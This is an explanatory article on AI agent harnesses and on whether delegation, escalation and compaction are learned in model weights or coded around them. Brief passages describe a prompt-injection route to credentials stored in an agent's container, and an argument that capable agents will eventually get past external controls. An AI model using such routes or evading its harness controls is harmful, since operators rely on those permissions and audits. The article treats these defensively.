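# Delegation, escalation and context compaction as behaviours trained into AI models

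## Models, harnesses and what makes a behaviour learned

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can work through a task in many steps. On long tasks, much depends on three behaviours. In delegation, an agent hands part of the job to another agent and uses the result. In escalation, it stops to ask a person for information, a decision or permission. In compaction, it replaces a long working history with a shorter version so that it can continue. In the early agents of 2022 and 2023, programmers supplied these behaviours through code and written instructions. Since 2025, several developers have said that they train some of them into the model itself, mostly by reinforcement learning, which runs the model on tasks, scores the results and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what the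 model does, what the program around it does, and which of the two training can change.

### One task through the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. Its weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds to any input. Its context window is the most text it can take into account at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no loop and no memory from one call to the next. The harness is everything that turns the model into an agent: the prompts, the tools, the handling of context, the permissions and the loop that calls the model. Many writers use "scaffold" for the same software. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that executes, but concedes that "harness"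 covers both in products such as Claude Code.

Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes how a minimal agent he wrote in Python handles a request such as "fix the tests". The harness first checks which branch of the code is open and whether a project document names the command that runs the tests. It combines this information with its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends everything to the model as one prompt. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and its arguments, in this case the shell command for running the tests.

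Before running the command in the model's tool call, the harness checks that it supports the tool, that the arguments are valid and that any file path lies inside the project. It also checks whether the action needs the user's approval. It then runs the command, appends the output, say three failing tests, to the history and calls the model again. The model now returns a call to read a file, and the harness reads it. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it and runs the tests again. The loop stops when a reply contains a final message and no tool call.

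All three behaviours can occur in this loop. The approval check is a form of escalation, and the harness can impose it even when the model shows no sign of doubt. Compaction is used when file contents and logs are close to filling the context window. Raschka's harness clips long outputs, removes repeated reads of the same file and compresses old events more heavily than recent ones. Delegation is useful when the agent needs the answer to a side question, such as which file defines a certain function. The harness can start a subagent to find the answer, with the original agent acting as orchestrator. Raschka restricts the subagent, for example to reading files only, and limits how many further subagents can nest below it, since otherwise several agents may duplicate work or edit the same files.

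### Hand-coded beginnings

The loop goes back to Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They put worked examples into the prompt of Google's PaLM-540B without changing the model's weights. In each example, a written thought led to an action, such as a Wikipedia search, and then to an observation containing the result. Six examples were enough for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia articles, and three were enough for a fact-checking task. The model continued the pattern, while the code around it ran the searches and set a step limit. If the loop had produced no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on fact-checking, the system fell back on a majority vote among answers that the model had reasoned out without searching.

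Delegation came to the harness with AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. In the forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a programmer reconstructed its prompt and found twenty commands, including one that started a new agent with its own name, task and prompt. The prompt also told the model to make its decisions "independently without seeking user assistance", but by default the code around the model waited for the user to authorise each command. AutoGPT's user guide calls the "continuous mode" that switches this off potentially dangerous.

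The programmer who analysed the prompt saw little value in the delegation. The new agent did not receive the results of earlier steps until he added a field for them, and he saw no decision it made that the main model could not have made. In his own version, he removed the calls between agents, which he says roughly halved the number of model calls, and added a command for asking the user a question.

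The reference design for compaction is *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which borrows from the way operating systems move data between memory and disk. A component called the queue manager tracks how full the context window is. At a first threshold, for instance 70 per cent, it inserts a warning, and the model can then call functions that save important facts to storage. At 100 per cent the queue manager evicts a block of messages, for instance half a window's worth, and generates a new summary from the old summary and the evicted messages, which stay searchable. Packer and colleagues call the memory edits "entirely self-directed". The model did choose what to save, but they obtained this behaviour by writing detailed instructions into the system prompt. The design is still used for comparison. For example, *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) reproduces a prompt of this type,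 which states that the window is full, requests a summary and forbids tool calls in the meantime.

### What reinforcement learning can change

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ with weights $\theta$. For an agent, the state is the task plus the history so far. *Self-Credit* (2026) formalises an attempt as a series of turns. At each turn $t$, the model writes a passage of reasoning, takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ from the environment. After $T$ turns, it gives a final answer and the attempt ends. The whole attempt is one rollout and receives a single reward $R$ of 0 or 1. In the coding task, $R = 1$ could mean that the tests pass. This is an outcome reward, because it depends only on the final result. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected reward.

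A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy task almost anything earns it. What counts is whether an action did better than could be expected, and this quantity is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward from that state, averaged over the actions the policy might take. The training step raises the probability of an action if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

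Nobody knows $V$ in advance, and the two algorithms that dominate this field estimate it differently. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict it. The critic is typically as large as the policy model itself, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, so it is expensive to keep in memory. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without a critic. It runs the same task $G$ times and scores each rollout against the others in its group:

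$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts at fixing the tests succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) works around this by collecting only samples with nonzero advantage before each update. Both algorithms also limit how much one update can improve the objective by changing any token's probability.

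In its usual form, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of a rollout. Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps helped or hurt the result, gets harder as rollouts get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns and often at over 100,000 tokens. Under GRPO, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. PPO's critic supplies a separate baseline for each token and could in principle distinguish the wrong call from the correct actions, though Zhang adds that the quality of those baselines is in dispute. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blends credit for the whole rollout with credit for single steps, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's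 own output was at each step. Its experiments use small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Credit assignment matters for delegation, escalation and compaction because the choice to start any of them may occupy one line in a very long rollout.

Training changes only the probabilities of tokens that the policy wrote, which limits what a model can learn. The training setup in *CriticSearch* (2025), for example, masks out the text that a search engine returned, so the model is not trained to predict it. If the harness compacts the history at 70 per cent of the window, the model writes no token that determines when this happens, and no update can improve the timing directly (though the model might still learn to write less and so reach the limit later). If a separate model writes the summary, the summary enters the rollout as outside text, as search results do. If the policy writes the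 summary during the rollout, and training counts those tokens, it can learn to summarise better. It can learn when to summarise only if it also writes the call that triggers the summary.

### Two definitions and the ground between them

Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, offer the most explicit formal account of the shift from harness to weights. In a pipeline-based agent, external handcrafted logic constrains and manipulates what the model would do:

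$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

The function $f_{\text{pipeline}}$ may be a coded workflow or just a prompt. ReAct, AutoGPT and MemGPT are therefore all pipelines in this sense, even where the model picked the next action, because a prompt leaves $\theta$ as it was. It puts worked examples or instructions in front of the question and so makes a certain pattern of output more probable. Sang and colleagues call the resulting behaviour elicited, as opposed to internalised. In a model-native agent the pipeline drops out:

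$$\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$$

The agent's policy simply is the model's policy, which training has shaped to map states to actions.

No working agent satisfies the second formula if it is read literally, because a model cannot run a shell command. Some program has to parse the model's output, apply the permissions, execute the call and end the loop. Compaction raises a deeper problem, because $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ takes the state $s$ as given. In practice, the harness composes the state by selecting the instructions, the tools and the part of the history that the model sees. Accordingly, in Hugging Face's glossary, only part of an agent's policy is in the weights, and the rest depends on the prompts, tools, memory and loop.

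Sang and colleagues describe the shift as gradual. In their definition, capabilities move into the weights progressively, and they expect a transition from 2025 to 2027 during which software frameworks still mediate between model and deployment. Their survey also includes in-between cases. It lists SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns to make a model better at correcting its own answers, under the pipeline heading. The training changed the weights, but a fixed procedure still prescribes the correction. A formula for the agent as a whole cannot represent this common combination. It makes more sense to classify each behaviour separately, since the same agent may have learned to use tools and still depend on a coded threshold for its summaries.

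### Three degrees of learning

At the lowest degree, the harness produces the behaviour through a rule or a prompt. MemGPT's queue manager is a clear case, with its thresholds in code and its instructions in the system prompt. AutoGPT's command for starting another agent also belongs here. The model issued the command in its own output, but it did so because the prompt listed the command. The evidence for this degree comes from reading the code and the prompt, and from deleting the threshold or instruction, which should stop the behaviour.

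At the middle degree, the harness triggers the behaviour, and training improves how the model carries it out. SCoRe is an example for self-correction. For compaction, Cursor used reinforcement learning to train its coding model Composer to write summaries, and the method CompactionRL also trains summary writing this way. Demonstrating this degree requires holding the harness and the trigger fixed and changing only the weights. Yao and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind on two smaller versions of PaLM. With prompting alone, the ReAct format did worst of the four methods they tried. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful trajectories, it did best, and the 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. This fine-tuning was imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the gain still came from the weights because the format stayed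 the same.

A higher final score would not prove that a model has learned to summarise, because the same training may have made it a better programmer without improving its summaries. A cleaner control is to have the version from before this training write the summaries while the trained version does everything else.

The highest degree is model-initiated behaviour that comes from training. The model produces the call that starts the behaviour, at a moment that no rule or instruction prescribes, and then carries it out. Saying that the model "decides" means only this. MemAct, which Sang and colleagues discuss, is an example. It makes context management a tool that the agent learns to call depending on the state of the task. For delegation, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 is the best-known candidate. The test here is to offer the tool with a bare description, remove all advice on when to use it, and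 compare the model with its earlier version. The trained version should use the tool when it helps and not otherwise. It should also beat a fixed threshold with the same token budget, because if the model has only learned to summarise whenever its context is 70 per cent full, one line of code could do the same.

Good results under a detailed prompt do not settle whether a behaviour was learned, because prompts and harnesses can produce large gains without any change to the model's weights. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Yao and colleagues' frozen model with one or two examples in its prompt beat systems trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points. In Packer and colleagues' test of recall from earlier conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent of questions correctly with a summary of those conversations and 92.5 per cent with MemGPT, which could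 search the full record.

Such gains can also be fragile. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and reports that changes as small as swapping in synonyms could disrupt that success. Someone who saw only the successful runs might well have credited the model with a skill at planning. The same mistake is easy to make with a commercial agent, because users receive the model and a long system prompt together. Outsiders can sometimes vary the prompt and the tools, but they can rarely run the model as it was before the training, so for closed models the evidence for the two higher degrees comes largely from the developer.

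## The case that training will replace most of the harness

Some engineers and researchers expect most of today's harness code to disappear because models will learn to do what it does. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes a cycle in which developers train a model inside a harness, the model learns to do part of what the harness did, and the developers delete that part. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, expects the next generation of models to absorb almost all harness code and predicts that teams who treat theirs as a permanent product will spend a year removing it. Sang and colleagues give the theoretical reason to expect training to replace harness code.

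### From stale guesses to trained behaviour

The argument starts from the reason harness code exists. In an engineering post on long-running coding agents, Anthropic writes that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, developers write code that splits a job into small pieces because they assume the model would otherwise lose track of the whole, and they add a separate planning call because they assume it would otherwise start work without a plan.

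McAteer describes two curves, one for what the harness requires of the model and one for what the model can do. In 2023, AutoGPT required far more than models could do. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36 per cent of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Code editors such as Cursor then required less of the model and left a person in control of the loop. McAteer thinks that by the end of 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the harness was limiting what models could do. In February 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, put the model back in control of the loop.

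Code built on an outdated assumption about a model can make the results worse. Lee retells how the engineer Lance Martin built a research agent in 2024 as a fixed workflow. One model call divided a request into report sections, parallel workers each researched and wrote one section, and a last step combined them. Models could not call tools reliably at the time, so the code made the decisions. Martin later rebuilt the agent with subagents that could use tools but kept the parallel writing, and the sections did not fit together. The reports improved when he moved all the writing into one final step.

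So far the argument would hold however models got better, and Martin trained nothing. Training comes in with the further claim that learning from results finds better behaviour than a programmer can write down. Sang and colleagues begin from a gap in the data. The text used for pretraining contains many questions and answers but few records of the steps in between. They write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ over all the reasoning paths $R$ that could lead to it:

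$$P(a \mid q) = \int_R P(R \mid q)\, P(a \mid R, q)\, dR$$

Prompting with worked examples does not change the model's own $P(R \mid q)$. Fine-tuning on recorded paths would, but someone has to produce the records. For a task such as writing a research report, this is very expensive and sometimes impossible for people, while records generated by a model are limited by that model's ability. Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result, so the model can try its own paths and may find some that nobody had thought of. Pretraining makes this practical because the model starts from sensible attempts rather than random ones.

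Sang and colleagues develop this reasoning for planning and then extend it to other abilities. They concede that when agents collaborate, it is hard to divide credit for the team's result among agents that act at the same time, and that each agent's environment shifts as the others learn. Training finds better rules only to the extent that the reward measures what the developer wants, and Sang and colleagues warn that in web research, outcome rewards may reinforce spurious correlations and so amplify made-up facts.

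Lee adds a reason to remove harness code before training as well as after. If the harness retries every failed tool call, the model never has to learn how to recover from one. If the harness picks the tool or ends the run at a time limit, the model gets no practice at choosing or stopping. This fits the constraint that training can change only the tokens a model writes. Lee therefore wants the training harness to permit as many actions as possible and the harness used with customers to permit few.

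### The bitter lesson, applied to agents

This argument builds on Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In Lee's summary, Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have always eventually beaten methods that encode human cleverness. Hand-designed image features lost to neural networks, and hand-crafted chess heuristics lost to AlphaZero. Lee takes a working rule from Hyung Won Chung of Meta that developers should add as much structure as today's computing power calls for and remove it later, because it becomes a bottleneck as computing power grows. Lee acknowledges that Chung was talking about model architectures, but applies the rule to agents, treating a harness as lasting about 90 days and asking how long each part would take to remove.

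Sutton's lesson supports a weaker claim than Lee's prediction. Under Chung's rule, developers should add structure now, so the harness could be large at any given moment. The lesson also favours learning over hand-coding, but it doesn't settle where the learned result should be stored. Lee mentions two research systems, Meta-Harness and AutoHarness, that use a model and an automatic search to write better harness code. They replace human cleverness with computation, as Sutton would recommend, but they produce more harness. Lee replies that such a harness is overfitted to the tasks it was tuned on and mostly makes up for the current model's weaknesses, so the next release will make it obsolete. That is plausible, but Lee gives no figures to support it.

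### What developers have deleted

The best-known deletion is in Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every request. McAteer cites Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said at a conference in July 2026 that the team had cut this prompt by 80 per cent. Shihipar explains the cut in a transcript published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Shihipar then wrote Anthropic's account, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), which puts the cut at over 80 per cent for the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and reports "no measurable loss" on its own coding tests.

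Neither account mentions training the models on the deleted rules. Shihipar credits the new models' better judgement. The old prompt told the model to write no code comments by default because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones, and Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong. The new prompt tells the model to match the surrounding code's comments and style. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar says the new models "want a smaller system prompt" and that examples tend to constrain them. Outsiders cannot trace the change to any particular training because Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Opus 5, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* points out.

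Some of the deleted text was probably already redundant or harmful. Anthropic removed instructions that appeared in both the prompt and the tool descriptions, and found requests in which the prompt, the user and other files gave conflicting instructions about comments. Willison quotes a similar finding from OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6 that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15 per cent and cut total tokens by 41–66 per cent in a sample of internal tests. If those tests compared prompts on the same model, as the wording suggests, the gain came without any change to the weights.

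A proper test of absorption would compare two models under two prompts. Let $S(m, p)$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$. If the new model has taken over what the long prompt used to supply, cutting the prompt should hurt the old model and leave the new one unharmed:

$$S(\text{old}, \text{long}) - S(\text{old}, \text{short}) > 0$$

$$S(\text{new}, \text{long}) - S(\text{new}, \text{short}) \approx 0$$

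Anthropic has reported only the result for new models, and without numbers. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that old models still receive the full prompt, which hints at the result for them. Even clear results for both old and new models would leave open whether Anthropic had trained these behaviours on purpose or simply built a stronger model. Only Anthropic could find out, by training the model again without the relevant tasks.

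"No measurable loss" also depends on what the evaluations measure. Wu says the team optimises mainly for capability, meaning whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests. It is still building checks for behaviour that annoys users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Unwanted comments do not make a test suite fail, so a rule about comments could have been useful without affecting the score.

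*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), an outside comparison, covers an earlier and much smaller cut. It compares the prompts before and after the move to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and finds that they shrank from 188 lines to 169. It says some quick fixes "seem to have been folded into the model", but this is an inference from the text of the prompts, and ordinary tidying would look the same.

Anthropic's experiment with a harness for building whole applications is better evidence, because it concerns working parts and not only wording. The engineer who ran it first cut the harness back radically, but could not match the original's performance or tell which parts mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time. The harness had made the model work in sprints, one feature after another, and with Claude Opus 4.6 the engineer could drop the sprints. The engineer kept the planner,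 because without it the model built applications with fewer features, and a separate evaluator, because it still helped on the hardest parts of a build. The newer model could therefore work without one form of task division that had been coded into the harness. But the engineer changed the model and the timing of the evaluation along with the sprints, and attributes the result to general gains in planning and long-context work.

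McAteer quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was natively trained to work across several context windows through compaction. McAteer does not name any harness code that OpenAI deleted as a result. The cycle of training, absorbing and deleting therefore combines one company's claim about training with another company's deletion. McAteer's broader evidence, the jump in agent performance around Christmas 2025, does not show that training led to the deletion either. McAteer quotes Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the Transformer architecture, as saying that the harness, the post-training and the pretrained models all changed at about that time.

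### Behaviour that moved to another layer

Removing one part of a harness can also mean that another part now does its job. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early when it was, by its own estimate, near its context limit, so Anthropic's harness cleared the window and started a fresh agent with handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight". But long jobs still outgrew the window, so after removing the resets Anthropic relied on the automatic compaction in its agent development kit, which is also part of the harness.

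Much of the Claude Code prompt moved in a similar way. Anthropic put its instructions on verification and code review into skills, files that the model can load when a task calls for them, and left tool instructions in the tool descriptions. Total instructions therefore fell by less than the 80 per cent cut from the system prompt. The model now chooses when to load a skill, so part of the decision has passed to it, even though the text remains outside. The work of searching did pass to the model, which writes ordinary shell commands now that the team has dropped its dedicated search tools.

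The harness has gained a component for handling approvals. Claude Code used to ask the user before many actions. In its "auto mode", as Shihipar explained to Willison, a second model checks each tool call against the conversation and the user's instructions. The user sees fewer questions because this classifier in the harness now handles these approvals, so the reduction is not evidence that the working agent has learned when to ask.

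Delegation shows that a new model can also create a need for code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises developers to delete instructions to verify work, and older harness steps that do the same, because the model checks its work unprompted and the extra instructions make it check too much. It also warns that Opus 5 delegates to subagents more readily than its predecessors did, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. Claude Code's standard prompt therefore includes an instruction on delegation for this model, and developers can set hard limits on how deeply subagents nest and how many run at once. McAteer proposes measuring progress by how much of the harness developers can delete at the same level of capability, but that measure would have to subtract additions like these.

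Some of what Anthropic deleted from its harness had been limiting the model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3 to 61.6 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of web research, when it could write code to filter its own tool outputs. Because the same model did better when the harness left it more of the decisions, the result is good support for Chung's point about structure as a bottleneck, though the comparison cannot show how the model learned to filter.

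### What the model should not absorb

Even those who expect training to replace most of the harness would keep some of it. McAteer exempts permissions, identity, trust and legibility, and gives a reason for the first: "A model that absorbs permissions into itself has dissolved permissions." A permission is a limit set on the agent from outside. Training can make a forbidden action very improbable in states like those seen in training, but a check in the harness blocks the action however probable it is. If developers remove the check because the model behaves well, they rely only on the model's trained tendency to avoid the action.

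In security, the argument about stale guesses can also be a reason to build more harness as models improve. An early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service kept access credentials in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so an attacker who slipped instructions into the model's input only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Narrowing the credentials' powers would have helped, but it relies on the assumption that the model can't do much with a limited credential, which may prove wrong for a more capable model. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the model's reach.

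Lee would keep a list of permitted tools, approval for actions that change things, an audit log and a kill switch in any product. Lee would also keep subagents for work that is truly parallel or needs a separate context. Guardrails and observability are two of the nine parts in Lee's own inventory of a harness, so "almost all" can only refer to the code that makes up for weak models. Lee is less firm than McAteer about external controls, describing them as fences that a capable agent will eventually get past, and holds that only alignment through training keeps up with capability. Sang and colleagues expect the surrounding system to stop compensating for what models lack and to provide services such as agent identity, communication between agents and a record of their actions.

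Escalation is hard to assign wholly to the model or the harness. McAteer thinks the harness will become an interface to human attention that governs when an agent may interrupt, what it may decide alone and what needs approval. McAteer calls this interface the one thing no future model will absorb, yet also expects it to learn from every correction a user makes. The two statements are consistent only if they concern different decisions. Rules about which actions require approval can remain outside the model, while training might teach the model to judge when a question is worth a person's time.

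## The case that the harness stays essential

People defend the harness for two reasons. The first is that the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another, so the surrounding code must contribute to performance. The second is that code the model cannot change should enforce the limits on an agent, however capable the model becomes. Either reason can hold without the other. A future model might need none of the harness's planning steps or retry rules, but its users could still want the harness to restrict its access to the production database.

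### The same models in seven harnesses

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the same 274 workplace tasks in each of seven harnesses, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Each harness kept its own prompts, tools and context management. Automatic checks of the finished files and records gave partial credit for each completed part of a task, but a run scored zero if the agent tampered with protected resources, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness.

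Part of the Qwen gap comes from a mismatch in tools. In 261 Goose runs, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that Goose does not have, 68 of them to a file-reading tool called "read" or "read_file". Goose is designed for models to read text files through the shell, which other models did. The failed calls occurred on only 33 tasks, so they cannot explain the whole gap. In some other runs, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan. Qwen may have learned the name "read" in training, and if so, the harness mattered so much because of that training.

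Poor compaction code also did damage. In 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the harness Nanobot, a notice about compaction replaced a tool's result before the model had seen it. In one repair task, the agent kept rereading small pieces of source code and didn't start writing its fix until the 46th request.

Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). This supports the view that training will replace harness code. But the harness's effect on how many tasks were fully completed did not shrink in the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average, fully completed 23 per cent of tasks in Claude Code and 32 per cent in the Hermes harness. Yao, Tan and colleagues ran each combination of model and harness only once, so some of these differences are due to chance.

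### Success rates and costs

Other experiments give different estimates of how much the harness affects success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a larger gap on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5 scores 33.9 per cent in one harness and 49.6 per cent in another. Those entries come from different teams, so the harness may not be the only difference.

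*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests compaction more directly. It compares two configurations of one harness on three coding benchmarks. One gives the model the full conversation. The other mechanically shortens older tool results as the context window fills, and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. Success rates differed even though the model's weights stayed the same. To show that trained compaction improves results, researchers therefore need to compare it with simple code like this as well as with the full history.

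*When the Harness Outweighs the Model* (Vaughan, 2026) reviews Claw-SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark in which GLM 5.1 solved 19.1 per cent of tasks when a minimal adapter connected the harness OpenClaw to the test, and 73.4 per cent with the full adapter. Vaughan attributes the 54-point gap to the full adapter's ability to recover from failures. But the adapter also extracts the finished patch for grading, so the minimal version may have lost work that the model had done correctly. In a more ordinary comparison from the same benchmark, scores spanned 27.4 points across harnesses with one model, and 29.4 points across models in one harness.

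Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to separate the influence of the model from that of the harness statistically. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most models ran both in a general-purpose harness and in one built for the specific test. Cost and the benchmark alone explained about half of the variation in accuracy (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519 on a logit scale). Adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price, which Gundlach and colleagues equate with roughly two years of falling inference prices.

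That result does not mean that harnesses matter more than models in general, because how much each factor explains depends on how varied the sample is. The 18 frontier models leave out the weak ones that would make the choice of model look decisive. Gundlach and colleagues add that all their comparisons are against one general-purpose harness, and that the specialised ones may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Lee makes the same complaint about automatically written harnesses. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the specialised harness made some models better and others worse, which a simple ranking of harnesses would hide.

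### Thirty-five releases with one model

If harness code matters, work on it should improve an agent's performance. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by changing the harness while keeping the model fixed. They connected 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, to the same 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each release made two attempts at each of 50 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 runs in all.

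The share of bugs solved varied between 23 and 39 per cent with no significant trend, and it peaked in one of the earliest releases. Token use trended upward, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest, an increase of over 70 per cent.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs in the success rate to the harness, because the two runs of each release gave similar totals. But the two runs disagreed on 12.3 per cent of tasks, which is enough to estimate how far chance alone would move a release's average:

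$$\text{SD} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.123/2}{2 \times 50}} \approx 0.025$$

With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. The observed range of 16 points is wider, so the harness probably had some effect, but much of the movement could be noise.

The evidence on token use is stronger. Between two releases a day apart, token use rose by 52 per cent while the success rate stayed at 26 per cent. Developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool outputs to the model. Every automated check passed because none measured how many tokens the agent used.

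These results give evidence for both sides. A change in the harness can raise an agent's costs by half even with the same model, and users who notice are likely to blame the model. But months of added harness code produced no measurable gain in solved bugs, as critics of large harnesses would expect. Later harness releases may have suited newer models better, which a test with one fixed model can't show.

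### Training a model to rely on the harness

Developers can also train a model to work with a harness that handles more of the task. Lee argues that a model never learns to recover from errors if the harness always retries for it. But in *Harness-1*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) leave bookkeeping to the harness. They see little sense in using reinforcement learning to teach a model to remember which documents it has seen when ordinary code can keep the list reliably.

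Their 20-billion-parameter search agent has to find the documents that answer a question. After each search, the harness removes duplicates, cuts the results down to the sentences that best match the query and stores the full text outside the context window. It then displays a compact record of candidate documents, the current selection, the claims already checked and the remaining budget. The model decides what to search for, which documents to keep, what to verify and when to stop. Code therefore handles most of the compaction, though the model can reopen any stored document.

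This division makes credit assignment easier. If the agent returns the wrong documents, one cannot tell from the reward alone whether it searched badly, forgot something it had found or selected poorly. On hard questions, many early rollouts would also end with nothing selected and earn the same reward, leaving no differences to train on. The harness prevents this by filling the selection with the top eight results of the first successful search. The model then learns by editing that list, and its attempts vary enough to earn different rewards.

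Jiang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate runs by GPT-5.4 in the same harness and then applied reinforcement learning. Across eight benchmarks, the agent's final selections contained on average 73.0 per cent of the relevant documents. The next best open search agent, which has 30 billion parameters, reached 61.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 76 per cent. The original 20-billion-parameter model reached 26 per cent, but that comparison does not separate the effects of the training and the harness. The reinforcement learning used only questions about company filings, so the good results on other subjects are a sign of generalisation. They do not show how well the agent would work in other harnesses, because it used the same one throughout training and testing.

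### ARC-AGI-3 with and without the provider's harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the benchmark's maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested the model in two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for all providers and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses context management designed by OpenAI, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

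The widely quoted scores are 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. They come from different settings for how much the model reasons, "max" and "high", but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard harness (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.7 | 35.2 | 61.5 |
| low | 98.0 | 17.5 | 80.5 |
| medium | 98.4 | 38.6 | 59.8 |
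| high | 99.9 | 54.8 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 98.4 | 59.3 | 39.1 |
| max | 98.6 | 62.7 | 35.9 |

The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing roughly $17,000 to $23,000 against $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort at "none" beats the Standard harness at "max" by 34 points. TNW also corrects its earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

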